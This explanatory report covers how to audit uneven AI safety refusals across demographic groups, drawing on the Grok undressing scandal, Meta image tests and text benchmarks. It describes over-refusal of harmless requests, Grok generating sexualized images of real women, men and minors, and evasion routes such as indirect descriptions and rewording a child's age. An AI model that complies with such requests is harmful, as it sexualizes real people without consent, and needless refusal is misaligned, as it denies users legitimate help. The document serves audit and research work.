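# Uneven Coverage of Safety Refusals Across Demographic Groups and How to Audit It

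## What refusals are and how their coverage can differ

A refusal is a response in which an AI system declines to do what the user asked. Developers build systems that generate text or images to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapons instructions, sexual images of real people, or hateful material about a social group. These refusals do not always cover all groups equally. In an example from *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025), a language model declined a request for negative stereotypes about Mexicans but supplied a list when an otherwise identical request named the French.

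The target group is the people whom the requested content is about or would harm. Differences between target groups matter most after a publicized case of abuse, because developers usually respond with a patch, meaning a change to training, filters or instructions that aims to stop a particular kind of output. For example, xAI restricted its Grok system in early 2026 after users had made sexualized images of women with it. Women were the publicized group in that case, the group whose victimization prompted the patch. Whether such a patch also protects men, children, ethnic minorities or people whose abusers write in another language depends partly on where in the system the refusal arises.

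### Where a refusal comes from

Much of a language model's refusing behavior comes from safety training, in which developers show the model example requests and reward the responses they prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent a request seemed to express. This makes refusals sensitive to wording. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a neutrally phrased request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a request for the same details that sounded slightly more suspicious. The example concerns intent, not identity, but a group's name is also part of a request's wording, and a model that has seen many refused attacks on one group could plausibly learn to react to the name as much as to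 the attack.

System instructions are a second source. This text, usually called the system prompt, is placed ahead of the user's conversation by the company running the product. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a basic refusal policy in the system prompt that instructs the model to decline requests showing clear intent to cause severe harm. xAI found that including this policy greatly reduced the share of harmful queries the model answered. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 gives figures for a similar comparison. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model gave a harmless response to 94.67 percent of harmful requests without a system prompt and to 99.53 percent on the consumer site claude.ai, which uses one. Failures thus fell from 5.33 to 0.47 percent with no change to the underlying model. Test results for one product may therefore not hold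 for another built on the same model.

The remaining source is the safety filter, a separate program that blocks requests or outputs it classifies as unsafe. Filters tend to work by topic. xAI's model card describes input filters for topics including biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but does not mention one for the abuse of an ethnic or religious group.

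Image systems rely heavily on filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before a request reaches the image generator, a monitor that examines the input text and pictures, and a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the full system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the sexual content tests of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new models, the system blocked 89.1 percent of attempts, returned an acceptable picture in 10.4 percent, and showed the user a forbidden picture in 0.52 percent. OpenAI breaks these results down by policy category and not by who appears in the picture, so the forbidden pictures could depict women and men equally or be almost entirely of one sex.

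A patch can enter at any of these points, and its likely reach differs accordingly:

| Source of refusals | What a patch can change | What determines its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The example requests and the responses that developers reward | How far the model generalizes from the examples, which only testing can reveal |
| System instructions | The wording of the rules | The people the rules name, and the products that carry them |
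| Safety filters | The blocked categories, the classifier's training examples, or the score at which it blocks | How well the classifier recognizes the same abuse of a different group |

Instructions are the quickest to change. When an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, Anthropic addressed the problem largely by updating the claude.ai system prompt. An instruction's scope can also be read from its wording, unlike the scope of refusals learned in training. A rule about "real people", for example, covers more than a rule about "women". A stricter filter threshold formally applies to every group, but it will do little for a group if the classifier scores abuse of that group as mild. It may also do little for any group, since Khorramrouz and Levy ran Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its adjustable filters off, and again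 with them set to block content that was very probably unsafe, and found that the mix of responses hardly changed.

An outside tester generally sees only the final response and cannot tell which layer produced it. The tester can still audit coverage but can draw only limited conclusions about causes.

### Target group, requester and language

Coverage can vary with the target group, as in the stereotype example, with the language of the request, and with the requester's identity as perceived by the system, whether from a stated profile or a way of writing. A test that changes one of these while holding the other two fixed supports conclusions only about the one it changes. For example, if every request in a study comes from an anonymous user writing in English, a gap between target groups doesn't show how the system treats different users or what happens in Arabic.

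The point matters because the three do not always vary together. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models for jokes in which a speaker with one identity mocks a target with another. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the refusal rates for a wealthy speaker mocking a poor target and for the reverse differed by 67.5 percentage points. Reversing the roles changes both speaker and target, so the researchers also compared each pairing with requests that named only the target. Specifying a straight speaker raised Claude's refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 points, while specifying a janitor as the speaker lowered refusals by about 15 points on average across the tested pairings. Claude's refusals of jokes about a given group thus depended partly on the speaker named in the prompt. That speaker is a character,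 not the user, so the study is only suggestive about how refusals vary with the user's own identity.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two openly available models the same writing tasks and changed only how the requester came across. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, but the probability of refusal fell close to zero when the prompt was in African American Vernacular English with no stated identity. Two signals of a similar identity pushed refusals in opposite directions, so the requester is not a single variable. The tasks came from a collection of mostly harmless prompts drawn from Wikipedia, so the result is better evidence about who gets needless refusals than about who gets help with abuse.

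According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a model that reliably refuses a harmful request in English may comply when someone translates the request and adapts it to another culture, for instance by substituting a local extremist movement or slur. Moderation filters can also fail outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the developers of one recent filter report coverage of 119 languages, but independent evaluations of moderation tools still find such failures.

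Language can also change the ranking of target groups. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, sent 14 models adversarial prompts designed to elicit hate speech and recorded how often the models withstood them. In English, the models withstood prompts targeting women 3.35 percentage points less often than the average across groups, but in Portuguese they did so 0.53 points more often than average. Resistance to prompts targeting people with disabilities was below average in both languages, by 8.05 points in English and 4.07 in Portuguese. An auditor with only the English results would wrongly assume that women were also underprotected in Portuguese. Some of the shift may come from the test itself, because Brito and colleagues built the prompts from separate English and Portuguese collections instead of translating them, and the English average covers 13 groups while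 the Portuguese average covers nine.

The inference fails in the other direction too. xAI translated its harmful queries into five languages besides English and reported that Grok 4 answered a share that rounds to zero. This result is reassuring for those languages and the crimes the queries described, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses requests for milder abuse, such as demeaning jokes or stereotypes, equally for every target.

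### Why a refusal rate does not measure protection

It is tempting to compare groups by counting refusals and to call the most-refused group the best protected. The trouble is that systems refuse harmless requests as well. A request can be harmful or harmless under the developer's policy, and the system can refuse or fulfill it, which gives four outcomes:

| | System refuses | System fulfills |
|---|---|---|
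| Harmful request | Protection works | Harmful compliance |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |

Harmful compliance means producing harmful content that the policy requires the system to refuse. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. One system refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, while another refuses 50 of each. Both have a refusal rate of 50 percent, but the second produces harmful content five times as often.

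Real models spread out in much this way. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). These are some of their results on OR-Bench, a set of test prompts that probes the border between harmless and harmful:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
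| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Airavata, a model from India, refused two in five harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both counts and rarely refused requests.

The same separation appears within a single model across target groups. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 percent of harmless requests about Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. Yet its harmful compliance rate for that group was 0.19 percent, compared with 0.05 percent for LGBTQ people. A few responses could change rates this small, and the labels depend on the judge model, the language model that classifies responses as refusals or compliance. Still, there is no sign here that the extra refusals made the model safer, and many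 of them blocked people who only wanted to talk about Jewish life.

Partial refusals, which do what the user asked but add a disclaimer or an objection, don't fit neatly into the table. Khorramrouz and Levy count them as a separate category, while Brito and colleagues count any response that contains the harmful content as a failure, even if it includes a disclaimer. The second approach is arguably the right one for the people targeted, because anyone who circulates the text can delete the disclaimer.

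The opposite case is a response that doesn't refuse outright but contains nothing harmful. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to produce such answers. Their method scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores. A clearly unsafe response therefore scores zero however useful it is, while a safe partial answer can score higher than a bare refusal. Image systems do something similar. In OpenAI's tests with hateful prompts, 87.7 percent of attempts ended in an acceptable picture, 11.9 percent were blocked, and only 0.36 percent produced a forbidden picture. Someone counting only blocks would have judged the system nearly defenseless. Audits of such systems need to measure the rate of harmful compliance as well as the rate of refusal.

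### Counterfactual pairs and the refusal gap

To attribute a difference in refusals to the target group, a tester needs counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of requests identical except for one attribute, such as the target's gender. Khorramrouz and Levy made theirs from 800 templates with a blank for the group's name. They kept the wording short and generic because longer prompts tended to contain details that suited only one group. Requests with the same wording may still not be equally harmful. Brito and colleagues point out that a reference to watermelon can work as a racial slur in American English but is inoffensive in Portuguese.

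The refusal gap is the difference in refusal rates between two groups on comparable requests. If a system refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests about women and 40 of the same requests written about men, the gap is 10 percentage points in women's favor. The direction is worth recording because a gap reported without its sign, as in Kim and colleagues' main measure, does not show which group is better protected.

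A gap is also a net figure. In this example, the system might refuse both versions in 35 pairs, only the woman's version in 15, only the man's in 5, and neither in 45. The gap is then (15 − 5)/100, or 10 percentage points, but the swap changed the outcome in 20 pairs.

Now suppose that the developer patches the system after a scandal about images of women, and the tester repeats the same requests:

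| Target group | Refused before | Refused after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (publicized group) | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Men | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

Protection improved for both women and men, but men received only a quarter of the increase that women did, so the gap between them grew from 10 to 40 points. For any patch that raises refusals for the publicized group by a given amount, the question is how much refusals rise for other groups on equivalent requests. Whether the two increases should be equal is a separate question that depends on the standard applied.

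A group's refusal rate can rise only a little if it was already high. If the system had already refused 95 percent of the requests about men, that rate could have risen by 5 points at most, and a small rise would not have been evidence of neglect. The tester therefore has to report the rates before and after as well as the change. The tester also has to report these figures for harmless requests about each group, because a patch that makes a system refuse any request that mentions women would also produce the 40-point rise in the table.

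## Tests of deployed image systems by gender, race and age

The best-known recent patch to an image system is xAI's January 2026 change to Grok, made after the scandal over sexualized images. Grok is a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X that can generate pictures and edit photographs of real people. Soon after the patch, journalists reported that Grok would still undress men. These reports are weak evidence that the patch protected only women, the group in the publicized cases, because the tests were small and other testers could still undress women too.

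### Grok before the restrictions

Grok undressed women more than men months before the scandal. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and short-video tool with a "Spicy" setting that could add nudity the user had not explicitly requested. The technology site Gizmodo tried the setting on public figures. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) reports that it frequently produced topless or nude women, with subjects including Melania Trump and Martha Washington, while Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama appeared only mildly undressed. The difference persisted when the prompts were identical, and a male celebrity might only take off his shirt.

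Gizmodo found a difference in how far the system went when it fulfilled a request, so a tester who counted only refusals could have missed it.

Users began editing other people's photographs with Grok on a mass scale in late December. In Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, a 31-year-old woman described posting a picture of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini, and nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated on X. Reuters also identified several cases of Grok creating sexualized images of children. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, The Washington Post found that Grok at this point typically refused to generate nude images but complied when users asked for revealing clothes.

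Estimates of how many sexualized images Grok posted vary with the definition. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a statistical model to estimate a figure for men, women and children together, which was 65 percent, or just over three million. The difference between the two estimates is not the number of images of men and children, because the methods also differed.

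For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between December 25 and January 1. A Google vision model labeled each person's apparent gender, apparent age and clothing, and a manual check of 100 images supported the main proportions. Among the images with people, 74 percent showed women. About 55 percent showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 percent of those showed women.

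If everyone whom the model did not label a woman was a man, these figures imply that about 60 percent of the pictures of women showed minimal attire (0.55 × 0.81 / 0.74), compared with about 40 percent of the pictures of men (0.55 × 0.19 / 0.26). Grok's refusals may not explain the difference, because users may have asked for women in bikinis more often. Men were already among the subjects while public attention was on women and children, and they made up almost a fifth of the people in minimal attire in the sample.

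The women in the sample also looked younger than the men, with a median apparent age of 22.5 compared with 31.5. About 2 percent of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 pictures of young women or girls, some very young, in minimal attire. Most evidence about children comes from counting images that users had already made, because no tester can responsibly upload photographs of real children and ask for sexualized versions.

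### The January restrictions and the first retests

X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, without restricting whom the images could show. Ajder, an expert quoted in Fortune (2026), called this "a blunt instrument" and pointed out that a month's subscription was not much of an obstacle.

On January 14, X announced the actual patch, which had two main measures against images that undress real people, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Where such images are illegal, X would also stop all users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire, whether through that account or through the Grok chatbot inside X. Matthews (2026), in The Washington Times, noted that the announcement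 did not mention the separate Grok website.

The wording covers "real people", so as written it gave men and women the same protection. If men remained exposed, the technical measures probably either worked less well on pictures of men or did not work well on anyone in the places the testers checked.

In the best-known retest, a male reporter at The Verge, a technology news site, uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothing. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok complied for free in its app, in the chatbot on X and on its website, which did not require an account. Grok generated images of him in bikinis, fetish gear and a series of sexual positions. It sometimes returned a blurred picture but, in his words, "rarely resisted".

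For WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*, reporters used free accounts on Grok's website in Britain and the United States to remove the clothing from two images of men, and met no apparent restriction. The only obstacle in the British version of the app was a request for the user's year of birth.

Two successes in two attempts show that the edit was possible, but they are little evidence of how often Grok refused. If it had refused half of all such requests, both attempts would still have succeeded a quarter of the time.

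The same WIRED article contains evidence that women were still not protected. Bouchaud uploaded a picture of a person who appeared to be a woman to Grok Imagine, outside X, and asked it to put the person in a bikini, which it did. TechSpot (2026) reported that journalists from The Verge could still undress real women in images and edit them into sexualized poses in Britain, one of the places where X's location block was supposed to apply. They did this through X's mobile apps or websites, using free accounts.

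The clearest difference was between Grok's public replies on X, where the number of images fell sharply, and its private chat, app and website, which kept producing them. Someone who tested only images of women in the public replies and only images of men in the app would have concluded that the patch protected only women, even if Grok treated both sexes the same in each place.

### The two rounds of the Reuters test

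Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports the largest of the early retests. Nine reporters, six men and three women, submitted photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked Grok to alter the pictures to show the subject in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and often added that the person had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

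In the first round, from January 14 to 16, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the subject. In the second round, on January 27 and 28, it fulfilled 29 of 43 requests.

The rate thus fell from 82 to 67 percent, which looks like progress. Whether it could be chance is easy to check. Across both rounds Grok fulfilled 74 of 98 requests, or 75.5 percent. If that had been its true rate throughout, the standard error of the difference between the rounds would be:

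√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088

The observed difference of 0.144 is about 1.64 standard errors, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. If the system had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 3.

Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the 98 requests as independent. The reporters reused one another's photographs and sometimes followed a successful request with a more extreme one in the same conversation. One success probably made the next more likely, so the results provide less information than 98 independent trials would. Reuters could not tell whether changes to the model, changes of policy or randomness caused the lower rate.

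The test also lacks a baseline for Grok's behavior before the patch, because both rounds followed X's announcement. Comparing them can at most reveal a change during the second half of January.

It is also difficult to decide what counted as a refusal. Grok failed to deliver a sexualized picture in 24 cases, but it returned a message describing the request as inappropriate in only seven. In the others, it sometimes gave no response, showed a generic error or generated pictures of different, apparently artificial people. A safety filter may have caused some of these failures and ordinary malfunctions others. The result for the person in the photograph is the same on that occasion, but a malfunction offers no protection if the user tries again.

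Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. Other companies' systems could therefore readily recognize such requests. Because all three refused every prompt, their refusal rates could not differ between men and women in those tests.

### What a comparison of women and men would require

These are the main tests of Grok side by side:

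| Tester | Period | Subjects | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | August 2025 | Male and female public figures | "Spicy" video setting | Women often topless or nude, men mildly undressed |
| The Verge | After January 14, 2026 | One male reporter | Grok app, chatbot on X, website | Grok "rarely resisted" |
| WIRED | January 2026 | Two images of men | Grok website | Both edited |
| AI Forensics | January 2026 | A person appearing to be a woman | Grok Imagine, outside X | Edited |
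| Reuters, first round | January 14–16, 2026 | Male and female reporters | Grok chatbot | 45 of 55 fulfilled |
| Reuters, second round | January 27–28, 2026 | Male and female reporters | Grok chatbot | 29 of 43 fulfilled |

The August and January tests in the table involved different tasks. Gizmodo used text prompts and a setting designed to produce suggestive videos, while the later testers edited photographs. This difference could explain why men appear better protected in August and women in January, without any change in how Grok treated the sexes.

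The Reuters rounds included both sexes, but the article gives only combined totals, which could hide a large gap in either direction. If 37 of the 55 requests in the first round concerned men and 18 concerned women, Grok could have reached its total of 45 by fulfilling all 18 requests about women and 27 of those about men (73 percent). It could also have fulfilled all 37 requests about men and only 8 of those about women (44 percent).

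To measure the gap, a tester would need photographs of men and women matched for clothing, pose, framing and apparent age, and would have to submit them with the same wording in the same period. A company under this much pressure may change its system from one day to the next. If a tester tried women on Monday and men on Thursday, a filter update on Wednesday would look like a difference between the sexes. Because X's restrictions depended on product and country, and its earlier limit on account type, those would also have to match. The January tests made no such comparison, so they show that Grok failed to protect some men and some women, but not which group it protected better or which gained more from the patch.

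Clothing is the hardest thing to match between men and women. A bare chest is ordinary in a beach picture of a man but counts as nudity in one of a woman, so identical requests to remove a shirt are not equally harmful. A request to put a woman in a bikini may produce something like a holiday photograph, while the same request for a man is more obviously meant as ridicule. One of the Reuters reporters stated that purpose, telling Grok that he wanted to share a picture of a shy male colleague around the office as a joke. Grok complied, and it continued after the reporter added that the man had been abused as a child.

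### Later findings and the regulators

Sexualized images of women made with Grok were still appearing in the spring and summer of 2026. After an NBC report in April, X's safety team said it prohibited using its tools to undress real people. In June, WIRED found sexualized deepfakes of famous women, including the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on Grok's website, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some of the material disappeared soon after WIRED's inquiry.

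InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that users had learned to get past the restrictions with indirect descriptions. Some of the images were stylized, while others looked photorealistic. Like the January tests, these images confirm that the patch was incomplete, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many requests Grok refused for each image it produced. They also depict famous women, whom a filter may protect more or less easily than private individuals.

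Regulators acted quickly at first. The European Commission ordered X in early January to preserve its internal documents about Grok and announced an investigation on January 26. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it planned to prevent such images. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after X announced its restrictions.

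Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, called the restrictions "a welcome development" but kept its own investigation open. It described the case as a matter of the highest priority in early February and published another update in October (Ofcom, 2026).

In preliminary findings reported in June, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate protections from the start. The commissioner had also not yet seen evidence that xAI's new restrictions were effective, for women or for anyone else. xAI could have supplied this evidence by running the same requests before and after the change. Outside testers could do the same only if they had started testing before the scandal.

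### Race and age in Meta's image system

A more controlled test exists for race. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, Castleman and Korolova (2025) studied whether AI systems treat Black girls as older and more sexual than White girls of the same age, a bias psychologists have documented in people. In one part of the study, they tested refusals by Meta's image generator. They wrote requests for a picture of a girl with a sexually suggestive description and changed only her race, so the requests form counterfactual pairs. They submitted each version at least 15 times.

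Meta's system refused requests about Black girls less often than those about White or Asian girls, and the difference was widest for the youngest age tested. However, none of the differences between races was statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if every group had the same probability of refusal.

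That result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because 15 queries per group can detect only a very large gap. If the system refused 12 of 15 requests about one group and 5 of 15 about another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.025, below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 11 refusals against 5, a gap of 40 percentage points, the p-value would be about 0.066 and the difference would not be statistically significant.

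A study also needs a reasonable chance of landing on the right side of that threshold. For an 80 percent chance, with refusal rates around the middle of the scale, the true gap has to be roughly:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.25 / 15) ≈ 0.51

The audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 50 percentage points or more, and the threshold is slightly higher under Fisher's test, which is conservative with small samples. It would usually miss a true gap of 30 points, which would be a serious failure of protection. Castleman and Korolova had little choice about the number of requests. Meta offered no official interface for automated testing, so they used an undocumented one and risked losing access if they sent more.

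The way a request expressed the girl's age had a much larger effect. When the researchers expressed roughly the same age differently, refusals fell by 91 percent for Black girls and by 74 percent for White girls. If both groups had started from the same refusal rate, requests about White girls would then have been refused almost three times as often as requests about Black girls. The evidence of a racial difference was stronger with this second wording, but the samples were again too small to be conclusive.

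The drop itself is a bigger problem than the possible racial gap. It suggests that the system was reacting to particular ways of stating an age and often failed to recognize a minor when the request described her differently. This weakness exposes children of every race, and an auditor who states age in only one way can badly overestimate how well a system protects them.

### Differences in the pictures that systems produce

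Castleman and Korolova also examined the images that systems produced when they did not refuse. They generated 360 images with each of four systems and recruited 192 people in the United States to estimate the subject's age and rate how revealing her clothing was on a scale from 1 to 5. Six people rated each image.

In pictures from Meta's system, Black girls looked up to 2.2 years older than White girls of the same requested age, and their clothing was up to 0.27 points more revealing. With Playground, an openly available system, the differences reached 3.5 years and 0.77 points. A system could therefore refuse the same share of requests about each group and still sexualize one group more in the pictures it produces, much as Grok's "Spicy" setting did with women.

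The other two systems, Stable Diffusion and FLUX, showed no consistent racial difference of this kind. But for the two older ages, their pictures were more revealing than those from Meta and Playground, whatever the girl's race. Their refusal gap was zero only because they, like Playground, refused no requests and so protected nobody. Google's Imagen refused requests for pictures of minors so often that the researchers could not collect enough images to include it.

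IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* (2026) covers a report by AI Forensics on the misuse of openly available image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Auditors first need to check whether such a model has any protections. If it refuses nothing, comparing demographic groups becomes informative only after someone adds them.

None of these tests compared younger adults with older ones. They don't show whether a system that recognizes a sexualized picture of a 25-year-old as abuse would also recognize one of a 75-year-old, whose abusers may be more interested in humiliation than in arousal.

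### Religious and cultural clothing

Some abuse of minority women does not involve revealing clothes. WIRED's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* reviewed 500 images that Grok generated between January 6 and 9, 2026. In about 5 percent of them, users had made Grok either remove a woman's religious or cultural clothing or dress her in such clothing. Indian saris and modest Islamic dress were the most common examples. The figure covers only images that Grok produced, not requests it refused, so it cannot show whether Grok protected these women less than others.

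Systems can also remove such clothing when nobody has asked. In a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reported uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid services that generate images or professional headshots. Of these, 22 removed the hijab entirely and replaced it with generated hair. Testing turbans or hats as well would help show whether the services mishandle hijabs in particular or head coverings in general. The harm came from how the services fulfilled an ordinary request, not from a refusal.

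X's January restrictions concern bikinis, underwear and similar attire. A filter could therefore enforce them perfectly and still allow a deliberate request to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, as long as the picture left her otherwise fully dressed. The restrictions apply to everyone in the same terms, but they cover the kind of exposure that most women would fear and omit one that matters mainly to women who cover their hair.

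## Text experiments that change the target group

Text is easier to test than images, because a researcher can change the target group by replacing a word and can submit thousands of requests without using anyone's photograph. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025, and all of them found that language models handle harmful requests about some groups better than others, but they disagree about which groups. Disabled people rank near the bottom in one study and near the top in another, mostly because the researchers compared different groups and used different kinds of prompts. In several of the experiments, models handle harmful requests about women worse than those about other groups that face discrimination, despite the publicity about AI-enabled abuse of women.

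### The same request about 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy ran the simplest kind of test, using the 800 templates described earlier, which they had adapted from a mostly synthetic collection of prompts called WildGuardMix. They filled the blank in each template with each of five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities, which gave 32,800 requests. They submitted each request once to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with Gemini at both filter settings.

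The models generally refused requests about marginalized groups more often. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the highest refusal rates, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those with the lowest. Jews and Muslims had the highest rates of any religious group in every model, and Taoists the lowest. Among the five genders, Llama and Gemini refused requests about transgender men and women most often and requests about men and women least often. All the models complied most often with requests about heterosexual people, but the orientation with the highest refusal rate varied by model.

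Counts in the study's appendix put a floor under these refusal rates. GPT-4o refused all five gender versions of 644 of the 800 templates. Its refusal rate was therefore at least 80.5 percent for every gender, and no two genders could differ by more than 19.5 percentage points. The table gives the share of templates that each model refused for every group, followed in parentheses by a measure of how much the responses varied between groups:

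| Model | Gender | Nationality | Religion | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% (0.04) | 53.8% (0.17) | 63.8% (0.19) | 50.9% (0.12) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.6% (0.33) | 36.5% (0.23) | 41.0% (0.27) | 56.9% (0.21) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 61.8% (0.19) | 55.8% (0.16) | 67.9% (0.13) | 80.4% (0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters on | 64.4% (0.28) | 37.9% (0.22) | 56.1% (0.20) | 74.6% (0.16) |

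The measure in parentheses is Cramér's V, calculated here as √(χ²/2n), where χ² is the researchers' reported chi-square statistic and n is the number of responses. It is 0 when every group receives the same mix of refusals, partial refusals and compliance, and 1 when the group's name completely determines the response. Llama was the most uneven model on all four attributes and complied about twice as often as the others.

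With Gemini's filters on, the differences between groups were larger for every attribute, although the overall mix of responses hardly changed. The filters may have recognized abuse of some groups better than abuse of others, but a change in Google's service between the two runs could also have produced this result.

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for gender in GPT-4o. The study's main text gives a p-value of 0.087 for that comparison, while the appendix gives 0.209, which matches the reported statistic. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

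That null result is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it looks, because the chi-square test ignores the pairing of the templates. It treats every response as independent, but each group gets the same 800 templates, and a model that refuses a template about women will usually refuse it about men too. Suppose a model refuses 680 templates about one group and 656 about another. A chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.11. But if the model refused 650 of the templates for both groups, then swapping the group changed the outcome for 36 templates, of which 30 were refused only for the first group and 6 only for the second. A paired test would show that chance produces a split this lopsided less than once in a thousand trials. Ignoring the pairing tends to hide differences, so it casts doubt on the study's one null result but not on its significant results.

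GPT-4o also refused so many of the requests that its refusal rates could not differ much between groups. It refused jokes less often, and Kim and colleagues found a large gap there. Its refusal rate was 25 percentage points higher for jokes in which a man mocks a woman than for jokes in which a woman mocks a man. The speaker changes too, so the gap may not be entirely due to who is being mocked, but it is unlikely that GPT-4o ignores gender.

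Khorramrouz and Levy then combined groups with high or low refusal rates into 24 intersectional groups, such as Mexican men, and tested GPT-4o and Llama on half of the templates. Combining two well-protected identities usually did not raise the refusal rate further. For example, the rate for Mexican transgender men fell between the rates for Mexicans and for transgender men.

When one identity had a high refusal rate and the other a low one, the combined group's rate usually differed significantly only from the lower one. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised refusals well above the rate for that nationality or religion alone, and in GPT-4o sometimes above the rate for transgender people alone. The rate for American men stayed at the lower of the two component rates, while combining low-refusal groups with women raised their rates to the higher one. A tester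 who knows the rates for two identities can therefore make a reasonable guess about their combination, but has to test it to be sure. The study had no category for race, age or disability, so its results don't cover groups such as Black women or elderly disabled people.

Khorramrouz and Levy showed with Llama that weak protection for one group can also weaken protection for others, so a gap matters even to the better-protected groups.

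### Disguised requests and the insults behind them

The requests in that study state openly what the user wants, whereas Brito and colleagues tested how well models resist requests that disguise it. Their benchmark, MiJaBench, contains 43,961 prompts about 16 groups, with 13 groups covered in English and nine in Portuguese, and about 2,000 prompts for each group in each language. Each prompt began as a hateful statement about one group, taken from the ToxiGen dataset for English or ToxSyn for Portuguese. A language model then rewrote the statement as a request set in an invented scenario and designed to get past refusals.

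The 14 models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four sizes each of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The researchers measured the defense rate, which is the share of responses that a majority of three judge models found to contain none of the requested harmful content.

Defense rates within a single model differed by up to 42 points depending on the target. In English, the largest model in each openly available family had a defense rate for Black people at least 15 points above its average across groups, and a rate for people with physical disabilities 7 to 20 points below that average. Qwen3-32B resisted 31 percent of the attacks on Black people, 8 percent of those on people with physical disabilities and 7 percent of those on people with mental disabilities. Defense rates were comparatively high for Mexicans and low for Chinese people, although both are frequent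 targets of xenophobia.

An earlier version of the work, *The Selective Safety Trap*, reported a largest gap of 33 points. The largest of many gaps can depend on a single model and a single pair of groups, so typical deviations from the average are more informative than either maximum.

Sampling noise can't explain deviations of this size. When Brito and colleagues repeatedly resampled the prompts, the uncertainty in any group's deviation was at most about 2.5 points either way.

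The more serious problem is that the prompts are not counterfactual pairs. Each group has its own set of hateful statements, although Brito and colleagues describe the attacks on different groups as identical. One published example says that Asians are usually short, while another says that Muslims learn from childhood to hate everyone who isn't Muslim. A model could reasonably be more likely to refuse a request built on the second statement, whichever group it named.

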